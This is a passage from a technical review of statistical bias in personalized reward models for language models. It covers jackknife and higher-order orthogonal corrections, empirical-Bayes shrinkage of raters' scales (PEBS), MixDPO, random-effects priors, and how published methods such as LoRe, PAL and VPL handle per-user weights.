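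2θ̂ − (θ̂_first half + θ̂_second half)/2.

Hahn and Newey's version instead leaves out one judgment per user at a time. It multiplies the full estimate by n and subtracts n − 1 times the average of the leave-one-out estimates. Neither version requires a formula for B, but both take more computation, as *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) notes, because each correction requires several fixed-effects fits.

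For Neyman and Scott's variance, both versions remove the bias completely, since the bias there is exactly −s²/n. For Rasch difficulties, the limit is about n/(n − 1) times the true value. If that approximation were exact, the jackknife estimates would converge to these multiples of the truth:

| Judgments (n) | Maximum likelihood | Leave one out | Split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | unavailable | unavailable |
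| 4 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

With four judgments per user, splitting each user's records in half turns an overestimate of a third into an underestimate of a third, because the bias at n = 2 is more than twice the bias at n = 4. Dhaene and Jochmans show that their method always enlarges the parts of the bias it does not remove, and that among splits into separate blocks, halves enlarge them least. The method cannot be used with two judgments per user, because a single judgment from each user carries no information about β when every user has a free taste.

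Splitting a user's record into consecutive blocks has an advantage over leaving out single judgments when the user's answers depend on earlier ones, as they might within a PRISM conversation, because leaving out single judgments assumes that they are independent. But splitting assumes that the user's behaviour is stable over time, so it would fail if people's tastes changed as they used the system.

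Dhaene and Jochmans simulated 100 people whose probability of saying yes depended on their previous answer, with a true coefficient of 0.5. With six answers per person, the correction changed the average estimate from −0.12 to 0.75 and raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from 3% to 83%. With 18 answers per person, it changed the average estimate from 0.30 to 0.51 and raised that share from 35% to 94%.

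No correction was best in every case. In a larger simulation with 500 people and six answers each, the jackknife intervals contained a true coefficient of 0.5 8% of the time, compared with 85% for an analytic correction designed for binary choices. When the true coefficient was 1.5, the jackknife intervals contained it 92% of the time and the analytic correction's intervals 0.2%. A developer who has six answers per person and doesn't know the coefficient in advance has no obvious way to choose between the two corrections.

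### Why double machine learning is not enough

Double machine learning is a popular method for estimating one parameter when many others have to be estimated first. Its estimating equation is orthogonal, which means that, to a first approximation, small errors in the other parameters don't change the equation's average. It also splits the sample, so that the other parameters are estimated from different data than the equation is evaluated on.

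Bonhomme and colleagues explain why orthogonality does not solve the incidental parameter problem. It removes the effect of the error e_u in a user's parameter but not the effect of e_u², whose average is of order 1/n, the same as the bias. The standard theory requires e_u to shrink faster than N^(-1/4), where N is the total number of observations. In PRISM, errors would have to be well below 0.08, but errors of order 1/√n are about 0.23. Meeting the requirement would take far more judgments per user than there are users, and an ordinary fixed-effects fit would already give valid intervals in that case.

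They estimate θ with an equation that is orthogonal to order q, which means that the first q powers of the error in the estimate of a user's parameter have no average effect on the equation. They start with the slope of the user's log-likelihood with respect to θ. They then take the first q derivatives of the user's likelihood with respect to the user's parameter, divide each by the likelihood, and subtract the part of the slope that these terms predict. The calculation uses probabilities under the model, so it adds no new parameters to estimate.

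The remaining bias is of order 1/n^((q+1)/2). Ignoring constants, going from first to second order reduces it from 0.20 to 0.09 at n = 5 and from 0.05 to 0.01 at n = 20. Confidence intervals are valid if U grows more slowly than n^q. PRISM has 1,391 users, which is more than 19² (361) but less than 19³ (6,859), so the smallest order for which n^q exceeds U is three. For the August 2024 Arena data it is eleven.

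In Neyman and Scott's example, the second-order equation no longer contains the user means, and its solution is the usual variance estimate with n − 1 in the denominator. Something similar happens with the letters when each user has one taste in a logistic model. The derivative terms are then polynomials in the user's total number of formal choices. That total can take only n + 1 values, so n terms are enough to reproduce any function of it, apart from a constant. Subtracting them all leaves the slope of the conditional likelihood, so the second-order equation gives the correct β when each user makes two judgments. Because there are only n terms to subtract, orders above n do not exist in this model, and the eleventh order is unavailable for a voter with three or four votes. Bonhomme and colleagues give a looser limit for binary choices in general, requiring only that the order be below 2ⁿ.

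Sample splitting is still necessary when the user parameters do not drop out. Orthogonality controls the average effect of an estimation error when that error is unrelated to the data in the equation, but an estimate based on the same judgments has an error correlated with those data. A platform would use some of Ana's judgments to make a preliminary estimate of her tastes and the others for the equation, then swap the two sets and average the results. With five judgments, the preliminary estimate would use only two or three and would often be infinite.

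### Higher orders in practice

Bonhomme and colleagues applied the method to 91,626 economics articles by 16,408 authors, with a median of four articles each. They estimated a single shared parameter that determines how far a strong co-author can make up for a weak one. Using the authors' estimated abilities without a correction gave 0.13. The first-order equation gave −1.89, the second 0.77, the third 0.47, and orders four to six between 0.41 and 0.42. The standard error was 0.04 without a correction and 0.18 at order six.

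The results can be checked against the average quality of co-authored articles, which is known to be 7.0. The uncorrected model implied an average of 8.4 and the second-order correction 9.1, while the fifth- and sixth-order corrections gave 7.0 and 7.1. A low-order correction can therefore be worse than none. Agreement between successive orders gives some reason to trust the result, although a formal test still detected a difference between orders five and six.

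This construction requires a full model of the choice probabilities. The method of Bonhomme, Jochmans and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Neyman Orthogonality in Moment-Condition Models*, requires independent observations instead. It approximates the target by a polynomial and estimates each power from a product of different observations, much as the harmonic estimator used runs of wins. Their simulation had 1,000 firms with several coefficients each, and the target was the average square of one coefficient. With the simplest preliminary estimates, the second-order method had less bias than no correction only when there were at least 60 observations per firm. When they stabilized one part of the preliminary estimates with a prior distribution, it had less bias than no correction at every number of observations tested, from 20 to 100 per firm.

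### Which methods work for a reward model with K weights?

In the standard personalized reward model, the log-odds that user u picks the first response in judgment i are w_u · Δ_i, where w_u is the user's weights and Δ_i is the difference between the two responses' features. If the user picks the first response in exactly one of two judgments, the log-odds that this happened in judgment i rather than j are w_u · (Δ_i − Δ_j). The weights cancel for every user only if Δ_i = Δ_j. But then the shared parameters θ cancel too, because they enter the model only through these features. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* describes this as the general way conditioning fails: the statistic that removes the user parameters also removes the shared ones.

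Conditional likelihood and random pairing could still work for a model that adds a shared reward to a few simple personal tastes. But both judgments in a pair would have to compare options that differ by the same amount on every feature with a personal weight. With eight continuous features, almost no pairs would qualify.

The corrections for the 1/n term extend to models with several weights per user. *Debiased Inference for Dynamic Nonlinear Panels with Multi-dimensional Heterogeneities* (Leng, Mao and Sun, 2024) derives a corrected likelihood for models in which every individual has their own intercept and slopes. In simulations of a logit model, the correction greatly reduced the bias without increasing the typical error, and it did better than the jackknife. The theory requires n to grow in proportion to U, and the shared parameters are a few average coefficients rather than a network.

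A corrected likelihood is probably the easiest of these methods to combine with a neural network, because the correction is one number per user that a developer could subtract from the training objective. At the true parameters, it is about K/2, or 4 units of log-likelihood for a user with eight weights. A record of 19 coin tosses has a log-likelihood of only −13.2, and a correction this large by comparison suggests that the approximation behind it is unreliable. The correction also breaks down for any user whose judgments are separated, since the curvature in its denominator goes to zero.

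The jackknife has a different problem with networks. Two training runs can learn the same rewards from differently mixed features, so averaging their parameters would be meaningless. A developer could jackknife predicted probabilities instead. Dhaene and Jochmans also describe a version that corrects the objective function, which doesn't depend on how the parameters are expressed. But halving the PRISM records would leave nine or ten judgments per user, and eight weights can fit at least 98% of coin-toss records of that length perfectly. If the half-records fit perfectly whatever the features are, their log-likelihood is zero for every θ. The corrected objective is then twice the original, so the correction has no effect. MultiPref's records, with 136 judgments per annotator, are long enough to avoid this.

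Higher-order orthogonal equations also allow several weights per user, but the number of derivative terms rises quickly. With eight weights there are 44 terms up to second order and 164 up to third. The construction works only if none of these terms is redundant. For logistic choices, n judgments allow at most n(n + 1)/2 non-redundant terms up to second order, so a user with eight weights would need at least nine judgments, not counting those set aside for the preliminary estimate. The method also needs one equation for every shared parameter, which is manageable for a few coefficients but not for a large network.

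No published reward model appears to use any of these methods to correct its shared parameters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, treating the learned features as known. The variational model in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* divides each user's judgments into one set for inferring preferences and another for computing the reward. This resembles sample splitting, but splitting does not remove the bias without an orthogonal equation.

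*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) fits a random-effects model to Arena votes, which estimates the distribution of tastes across users instead of each user's own tastes. To check the model, the researchers simulated 100 datasets of 80,000 votes each from the fitted model and re-estimated all the parameters on each one, without linking votes by the same person. The estimated penalty for inaccurate responses was off by at most 1.5%, except at the lowest accuracy score, where there were few responses and the estimate was 8% too high. The simulated tastes came from the same family of distributions that the model assumes, so the check does not show how the model would perform if that assumption were wrong.

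## What does shrinkage toward the population gain, and whom does it hurt?

A developer can estimate the shared parameters θ by averaging over the distribution of tastes across the population, without fitting separate weights for every user. The developer can then use the same distribution as a first guess about each user and adjust it using that user's own judgments.

### Averaging over tastes

Random-effects estimation scores a user's record by its average probability over the population:

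L_u(θ, ξ) = ∫ P(record of user u | w, θ) · g(w; ξ) dw.

Here g is the assumed distribution of user weights, and ξ stands for its parameters, such as a mean and a variance. The unknowns are now θ and ξ, and their number doesn't grow with the number of users. Maximum likelihood is therefore consistent as U grows with n fixed, if g has the right form and the records identify θ and ξ, meaning that no other values would produce the same mix of records.

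In the letter example, every user is e^β times as likely to switch toward the clearer letter as away from it, so the same ratio holds in any population. A normal distribution with a free mean and variance can also match the shares of users who pick the same side twice. The random-effects fit therefore converges to the true β = 1, where fixed effects gave 2, even if users' tastes are not normally distributed. This robustness depends on every user judging the same two pairs.

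The spread of tastes, by contrast, can be inferred only from how often each user's own judgments agree with one another. One anonymous judgment per user gives nothing to compare, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking more questions does not help if each user still answers only one. If two populations give the same distribution of anonymous answers to each question, no dataset of such answers can distinguish them.

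### The shrinkage weight

Suppose that one taste w has mean μ and variance τ² in the population, and that a user's own estimate ŵ is unbiased with sampling variance V. A compromise between the two is

ωŵ + (1 − ω)μ.

Sampling noise contributes ω²V to the average squared error, and the pull toward the mean contributes (1 − ω)²τ². The sum is smallest where its slope, 2ωV − 2(1 − ω)τ², equals zero, which gives

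ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

At this weight the average squared error is ωV. The table uses μ = 0, τ² = 1 and V = 4/n, the smallest sampling variance for n judgments on pairs that differ by one unit.

| Judgments (n) | Weight on own estimate (ω) | Squared error of own estimate | Squared error after shrinkage | Average estimate for a user at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
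| 20 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

Assigning everyone the population mean would give a squared error of 1. With two judgments, separate estimates are therefore worse than no personalization, while shrunken estimates are better than either. But shrinkage makes a user with a strong taste of +2, who picks the preferred side 88% of the time, look on average like someone who picks it 66% of the time.

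The table treats ŵ as roughly normal, but with two binary choices it can take only three values. An exact calculation with a normal population gives an estimate of 0.70 for a user who picks the briefer response twice, 0 for one who picks it once and −0.70 for one who never does. The average estimate for a user whose true weight is +2 is then only 0.54. All three estimates are finite, whereas maximum likelihood gives infinite estimates for users who pick the briefer response twice or never.

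With K weights, matrices replace τ² and V, and the amount of shrinkage differs by direction. If Ana has judged only pairs that are equally formal, her judgments give no direct evidence of her weight on formality, so the estimate comes from the population. Her judgments about brevity could still move that estimate if people who like brevity tend to dislike formality. Penalized fitting shrinks estimates in the same way. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) notes that, in market research, the hierarchical Bayes estimate of a consumer's tastes equals the estimate from a regression with a penalty for departing from the population mean, and that the inverse of the population's covariance matrix sets the strength of the penalty.

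### Who gains and who loses

The formula minimizes squared error averaged over users, not for each user. For a user whose taste lies a distance D from the population mean, the expected squared error is ω²V + (1 − ω)²D². This exceeds V, the expected squared error of the unshrunk estimate, when D is greater than √(2τ² + V). With two judgments the threshold is 2, so shrinkage makes no difference to the expected error for the user at +2 and increases it for anyone farther from the mean, about 5% of users in a normal population. With 20 judgments the threshold falls to 1.48 and shrinkage hurts about 14% of users, though it hurts each of them much less.

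Compared with a pooled model, shrinkage hurts a different group of users, those near the mean. The average already fit them well, so personalization mostly adds noise to their estimates. In the same example, 47% of users have a larger expected error after shrinkage than under the population mean when n = 2, and 29% do when n = 20.

Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that shrinkage can reduce total error even without a population distribution. Suppose three or more unknown quantities are each measured once, with normal noise of the same known variance V. Shrinking all the measurements toward a fixed point by a suitable amount, calculated from the measurements, gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. Noise makes the measurements more spread out than the true values, and their combined spread shows roughly how far to shrink them.

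The guarantee covers only the total squared error across users. Suppose 99 users have no taste for formality, one has a taste of +4, and V is 2 for everyone. Without shrinkage, the expected total squared error is 200. The standard version of Stein's method, due to Willard James and Stein, reduces it to about 19. But it estimates the unusual user's taste at about 0.4 on average, which raises that user's expected squared error from 2 to more than 13.

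### PEBS: shrinking raters' scales

Raj applied this method to the way people use a rating scale. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves the shared reward model unchanged and predicts a user's rating of a response as

rating = a_u · reward + b_u + noise.

The slope a_u is how many points a user's rating rises per unit of reward, and the offset b_u reflects how generously the user rates overall. Raj fitted both by least squares for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, who had each given 6 to 144 ratings. The variance of the fitted slopes includes sampling noise, so PEBS subtracts the average sampling variance to estimate τ², or uses zero if the result is negative. It does the same for the offsets, and shrinks slopes and offsets separately because their correlation was only 0.09.

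By Raj's estimates, offsets have a variance of 115.7 between raters, and a single rating has a noise variance of about 552. Shrinkage therefore keeps 51% of a rater's own offset when they have given five ratings, and 91% when they have given 49, which is about the PRISM average.

Raj measured the typical error in predicting held-out ratings, as the square root of the average squared error in rating points.

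| Method | Error | Improvement over pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, no calibration | 27.13 | −6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| Shrunken fit | 23.33 | 8.6% |

Most of the gain came from fitting raters separately, and shrinkage added another 0.40 points. The improvement over the pooled fit was smaller in harder tests. It was 7.6% when the held-out ratings came later and 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations.

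Shrinkage matters more for users with few ratings. It beat the pooled fit with five or more ratings per user, while separate fits needed 20 to match the pooled fit. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than pooling. Errors in the estimated variances, or ratings that do not fit the model, are a more likely cause than the trade-off between bias and variance, which is Raj's explanation. With the correct τ² and V, the formula cannot do worse than the population mean on average.

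PEBS increased the error for 392 participants, or 28.1%, relative to the pooled fit. Raj describes this as the usual harm to rare, truly extreme raters, and recommends checking the results for minorities. Shrinkage does hurt those raters, but the harm appears most clearly in a comparison with separate fits. The simple model predicts that losses relative to a pooled fit occur mainly among typical raters. An audit would need both comparisons to identify the raters whose error rises while the average error falls.

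Raj also proved that estimating τ² instead of knowing it adds little error when there are many raters, provided that tastes and estimates are normally distributed and the estimate of τ² comes from a separate group of raters. The bound is loose and allows about 38% extra error with 1,394 raters, while the extra error in simulations matched to PRISM was about 0.2%.

### Which part of PEBS does the work?

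Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, shrunken slopes alone by 0.74%, and both together by 8.58%. The gain from offsets remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Most of the gain from PEBS therefore comes from estimating whether a person generally rates high or low. This part of the gain has no counterpart in pairwise data, because the offset cancels when two responses are compared.

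The variation in results across datasets fits this reading. On PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated harm on a 0–100 scale, the gain was 9.66%, although neither component helped on its own. On MultiPref, where annotators compare responses on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the observed gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the shortfall to the normal model, which does not suit five-point comparisons.

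PEBS also failed with some base models. These tests used HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the error in coherence scores changed as follows:

| Base model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20%, not distinguishable from zero |
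| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% |

The two models with large losses gave nearly the same score to many responses, and a slope is hard to estimate when its input barely varies. When Raj trained the same base models to predict verbosity instead, the error in coherence scores fell by 42–43% on all four models. Since the "raters" were criteria, not people, these failures are evidence about how stable the calculation is, not how people differ. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three base models that Raj tried.

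### Why the ranking stays the same

If a_u is positive, a_u · reward + b_u increases with the reward, so the response with the highest reward stays first for every user and no pairwise prediction reverses. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. PEBS cannot represent both Ana's and Ben's preferences, because they rank the same two letters in opposite orders.

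The correction can still change how a language model trains. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give the ideal result, in which the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to

(starting probability of y) · e^(r(x, y)/λ).

Replacing r with a_u · r + b_u changes the response probabilities only through the slope a_u, which has the same effect as changing the penalty from λ to λ/a_u. The offset b_u multiplies every response's term by the same factor, e^(b_u/λ), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

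Raj tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Skywork reward model. With the uncorrected reward, performance collapsed once the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point, a measure of how far its output distribution had shifted, reached 1.0. With PEBS, performance did not collapse, and the reward assigned by a judge was 2.16 higher. In the ideal case, the offsets cannot explain this difference. If the slopes explain it, a developer might get the same stability by increasing the penalty on divergence.

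In another experiment, Raj relabeled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from test users rose by 8.8 percentage points in a single run with Llama-3-8B and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with a Mistral model. These users played no part in training, so the improvement cannot come from learning their personal scales.

Shrinkage can change rankings only if it acts on several personal weights, as in the model that Eldagla and colleagues fitted. They penalized each user's deviation from the average weights and tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. At every strength, the effect of the personal deviations on accuracy was within the noise. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, weights fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than weights fitted to a random other user. In an artificial population with built-in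 differences, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than a random other user's. Shrinkage can reduce noise in personal estimates, but this is useful only if the features capture differences between users that are worth estimating.

### MixDPO: a random strength of preference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments without a separate reward model. The implied reward of a response is its log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the starting model. DPO multiplies the difference in reward between two responses, Δ, by a fixed strength c and predicts the choice with σ(cΔ). *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead draws c from a distribution and averages σ(cΔ) over it. Economists call such a model a mixed logit.

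Two distributions were tried, a lognormal and a gamma, both restricted to positive values. The lognormal version approximates the average with 16 random draws, and the gamma version computes it with a formula. Training fits the distribution together with the language model, which adds about 2% and 10% to the running time for the two versions, respectively.

MixDPO draws a new strength for each comparison, so it doesn't use the information that several judgments came from the same person. Because c is always positive, varying the strength never changes which response is preferred. Imai and colleagues describe this variation as disagreement about how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality.

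This also makes the spread of c hard to interpret. If c is 0.5 or 3 with equal probability and Δ = 1, the average choice probability is 79%. An ordinary model with c fixed at 1 and Δ = 1.31 predicts the same 79%. A flexible enough network could adjust Δ in this way for every pair, matching the average probabilities without a random c.

Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the models' responses with those of a model that had received only supervised training. The table gives the percentage of wins.

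| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6* | 62.3* |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6* |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2* |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from DPO. Three of the twelve differences are significant gains, and two, both for the gamma version on HH, are significant losses. On PRISM, MixDPO with Pythia also increased the average margin between preferred and rejected responses across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment.

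The variance of c fell quickly during training on HH and more slowly on the other two datasets, which Imai and colleagues interpret as a measure of how much preferences vary. But a version with a fixed, untrained lognormal distribution also did well. In a second set of results for PRISM and Pythia, it won 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 58.7% for DPO and 61.0% to 65.0% for the trained versions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the changed shape of the loss rather than from learning how people differ.

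### When tastes depend on the questions

Ordinary random-effects estimation assumes that a user's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and pairs they judge. Chatbot data often violate this assumption because people write their own prompts. In PRISM, each participant's later pairs also came from the model they had rated highest, so their tastes affected which pairs they judged.

Suppose half the users judge only pairs in which the formal response is one unit clearer, and the other half judge only pairs in which it is one unit less clear. The first group has a taste for formality of +0.5 and the second has −0.5. This might happen because people who like formal writing ask for documents that suit it. With β = 1, the log-odds of picking the formal response are 1.5 in the first group and −1.5 in the second. A fit that assumes taste is independent of the pairs a user judges can match these log-odds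 exactly with β = 1.5 and no differences in taste. More users or longer records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. If each user judged both kinds of pair, their switches between the formal and casual response would provide information about β, and the error would shrink as n grew.

In Greene's simulations, which violated independence by design, random-effects estimates remained far from the truth even with longer records. The estimates for the two coefficients, both truly 1, went from 0.42 and 2.63 at n = 3 to 0.25 and 2.29 at n = 8. Dependence alone probably does not explain errors of this size and pattern. Arellano and Bonhomme (2006), in *Robust Priors in Nonlinear Panel Data Models*, simulated a logit model with milder dependence, and their random-effects estimate was 14% too high at n = 5 but only 3% too high at n = 10. They report that the estimate was less accurate when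 they strengthened the dependence or made the distribution of tastes less normal.

One remedy is to let the centre of the distribution depend on the user's known characteristics, so that shrinkage pulls each user's estimates toward those of similar users. This works only if the characteristics predict tastes. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency against the fitted slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

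Correlated random effects instead make the centre depend on the questions, for instance on the average feature differences in the pairs each user judged. This would still fail in the example with two groups, because nobody judged both kinds of pair. It can help a great deal when the questions vary within users. Arellano and Bonhomme simulated a linear model in which each outcome depends on the previous one with a true coefficient of 0.5, and a person's starting value is related to their personal parameter. The table compares random effects that ignore this relation with a version that includes it.

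| Observations per person | Independent random effects | Correlated random effects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In theory, both versions remove the leading term of the bias in this model, but the independent version was still more than 70% too high with 20 observations.

### One centre or several?

The population mean may not describe any user. If half the users have a taste of +2 and half have a taste of −2, the mean is 0 and τ² is 4. With five judgments and V = 0.8, ordinary shrinkage estimates a user at +2 as 1.67 on average. A model with two groups calculates the probability that the user belongs to each, and its estimate for the same user averages 1.90.

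The advantage depends on knowing which users belong to which group. Wu and colleagues cluster users by how often each item won in their comparisons, then fit one Bradley-Terry model per cluster. They prove that the fitted models stay close to the true ones when the clusters are only approximately right, but a user placed in the wrong cluster still gets a model of another group's preferences.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares two ways of predicting a new user's preferences from a few answers. Bayesian linear regression, which predicts each preference from the others and shrinks the regression weights with a normal prior, did better on every dataset than a mixture of user types. But when Raj held out whole conversations on PRISM ratings, P-GenRM, which groups raters around learned prototypes, reduced the error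 by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS.

### Priors chosen to reduce bias

The weights used to estimate θ do not have to match the distribution of tastes in the population. Arellano and Bonhomme ask which weights remove the leading 1/n term of the bias. They treat fixed effects as a special case that puts all the weight on each user's best-fitting taste.

They show that the bias of a random-effects fit depends on how much a user's best-fitting taste shifts when θ changes and on how far the assumed distribution differs from the true one. If either is zero, the leading bias disappears. Assuming a normal distribution also removes it in linear autoregressive models and in Poisson models of counts, whatever the true distribution. In a logit model, assuming a normal distribution does not remove the leading bias, and neither does letting the assumed distribution depend on the questions, unless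 the resulting distribution is correct.

The solution is to let the weights depend on θ. For the logit model, Arellano and Bonhomme discuss a choice due to Tony Lancaster. Let p_i be the probability that the user picks the formal response in judgment i. Lancaster's prior gives equal weight to equal ranges of the expected total, Σp_i, which amounts to weighting each taste α_u by

Σ p_i(1 − p_i).

A flat prior works on the scale of the expected total because small errors in that total have no first-order effect on the estimate of β. Simulations with 100 users and a true coefficient of 1 show that a flat prior on α_u itself does not work.

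| Judgments (n) | Fixed effects | Flat prior on taste | Normal random effects | Lancaster's prior | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

At n = 5, Lancaster's prior had a slightly smaller mean squared error than conditional likelihood (0.026 versus 0.028), because its estimates varied less. But the correction is only approximate for very short records. In the letter example with two judgments and users indifferent to formality, the estimate converges to about 1.23, compared with 2 for fixed effects and 1 for conditional likelihood.

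Most models have no such fixed formula, so the weights must depend on the data. One option is a normal distribution centered on each user's maximum likelihood estimate, with that estimate's sampling variance. This doesn't work for users whose judgments are separated, because their estimates are infinite. Arellano and Bonhomme derive their results for one parameter per user and say that allowing several would complicate the notation without changing the essence. With eight parameters per user, averaging over tastes requires an eight-dimensional integral for each user, which variational user models replace with a learned approximation.

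A prior that works well for fitting θ can give poor estimates for individual users. If every pair differs only in formality, all values of p, the probability that a user picks the formal response, are equally likely under Lancaster's prior. A user who picks the formal response five times out of five then gets a predicted probability of 6/7, or 86%, whether formal writing is popular on the platform or almost everyone else dislikes it. A developer who wants both good features and accurate personal estimates may therefore need one distribution for fitting θ and another for shrinking w_u.

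## Do current personalized reward models avoid the problem?

That depends on how a method handles user parameters while it learns the shared features. Several methods fit free weights for every training user together with the features. This is fixed-effects estimation, so the incidental parameter problem applies. Other methods compute a user's weights with a shared network, or adjust them slightly from a common starting point. These are less able to fit one person's noise, but they can learn the wrong features for other reasons.

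Developers usually test these models by how often they correctly predict new choices, which does not show whether the shared parameters are right. The claims below about where bias could enter therefore come from applying the econometrics results to each published training procedure, not from measurements.

### Free weights on shared features

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, is the simplest case. It starts from a frozen reward model that turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. A single matrix converts these numbers into K features, and each user has K nonnegative weights that add up to one. Training adjusts the matrix and all the training users' weights together, and each user counts equally regardless of how many judgments they gave. For a new user, the developer freezes the matrix and fits only the weights.

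Joint training is the step vulnerable to this bias. Bose and colleagues chose K by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. Their 643 training users from PRISM averaged 3.84 judgments each, so even K = 5 means about one free weight per judgment. At that ratio, the rule that bias scales with K/n gives no reason to expect the bias to be small.

Weights that add up to one cannot become infinite, but the features they multiply can, so the bias can remain. Suppose the two features are s times formality and −s times formality, where s is a scale parameter shared by all users. A user with weight w on the first feature then has a taste for formality of (2w − 1)s, which can lie anywhere between −s and s. Suppose also that nobody has any taste for formality and that everyone judges five pairs. About 6% of users will pick the same side all five times by chance. Increasing s makes their records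 more probable, and everyone else's fitted taste can stay the same if their w moves closer to one half. The maximum likelihood estimate of s is therefore infinite, however many users join, and the fitted model wrongly shows extreme disagreement about formality.

Real training stops long before that point, and a matrix that has to work for thousands of different prompts cannot adapt so freely to each record. But the example suggests that joint training on short records is likely to exaggerate how much users differ.

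Once the matrix is frozen, a new user's judgments cannot distort the features. The remaining problems are noise and separation. After a single judgment, the best-fitting LoRe weights put all the weight on the feature that most favours the chosen response, because no other weights make that choice more probable.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train the whole network instead of one matrix, and their user weights can take any value. They also prove a bound on the gap between the average loss in training and the average loss on new data. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is smallest when every judgment comes from a different draw of a rater. Minimizing the bound therefore seems to require the worst possible data for such a model, because if each rater is new and has K free weights, the weights can fit any single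 judgment perfectly, and the data carry no information about θ.

The bound's assumptions resolve the contradiction. Its basic form covers a single prediction rule chosen in advance, with no weights left to fit. A second form covers the best rule from a set of candidates and includes a term for the size of that set, which can grow in proportion to the number of users. Barreto and colleagues also draw raters with replacement, so in a finite population the same people eventually return and n grows. They mention that the free weights can be removed by computing each user's weights from a few judgments during training, exactly as for a new user later. Only θ is then free, and the bound applies to the loss after adaptation.

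Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of K prototypes. In one version a prototype is an ideal point among the possible responses, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to the user's own blend of these points. Training fits the prototypes, the shared network and every user's blend together. For a linear version of this model, with D numbers describing each response, they prove that the excess prediction loss is at most about

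√((D² + KD + KU)/(Un)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. As the number of users grows, the first two terms vanish and √(K/n) remains. Without prototypes, D would take the place of K, so the shared structure saves a great deal of data. But the guarantee stops improving once the population is large. With two prototypes and four judgments per user it is about 0.7, for a loss that can only range from 0 to 1. An upper bound does not prove that the error really is this large, and it concerns predictions, so it says nothing about whether the prototypes themselves are right.

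### A distribution over users

In variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method that Bose and colleagues use as a baseline, a network called an encoder takes a user's judgments and produces a distribution over a list of numbers that summarizes their preferences. A second network computes the reward from a response and a draw from this distribution. All users share the encoder's parameters and none has free weights of their own, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of users.

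This kind of training approximates random-effects estimation. If the approximation were exact and the assumed population distribution correct, the shared parameters would be consistent as the number of users U grows. A poor encoder or a wrong population distribution can introduce bias, and adding users does not necessarily reduce either error. A more practical problem is that the encoder may give nearly the same output for everyone when judgments are few, in which case the model falls back to a pooled reward.

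*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents VRF, a method intended to prevent this. Its encoder turns each judgment into an estimate with its own variance, then combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one judgment gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and another gives 3 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 1.4 with variance 0.8. VRF then measures how close the user's distribution is to each of K learned reference distributions and gives the closer ones more weight in the reward.

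VRF's last step pulls uncertain predictions toward 50%. It divides μ, the weighted average of the K features' reward differences, by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is their weighted variance, and then converts the result to a probability. With two equally weighted features whose differences are +2 and −1, this lowers the probability from 62% to 59%.

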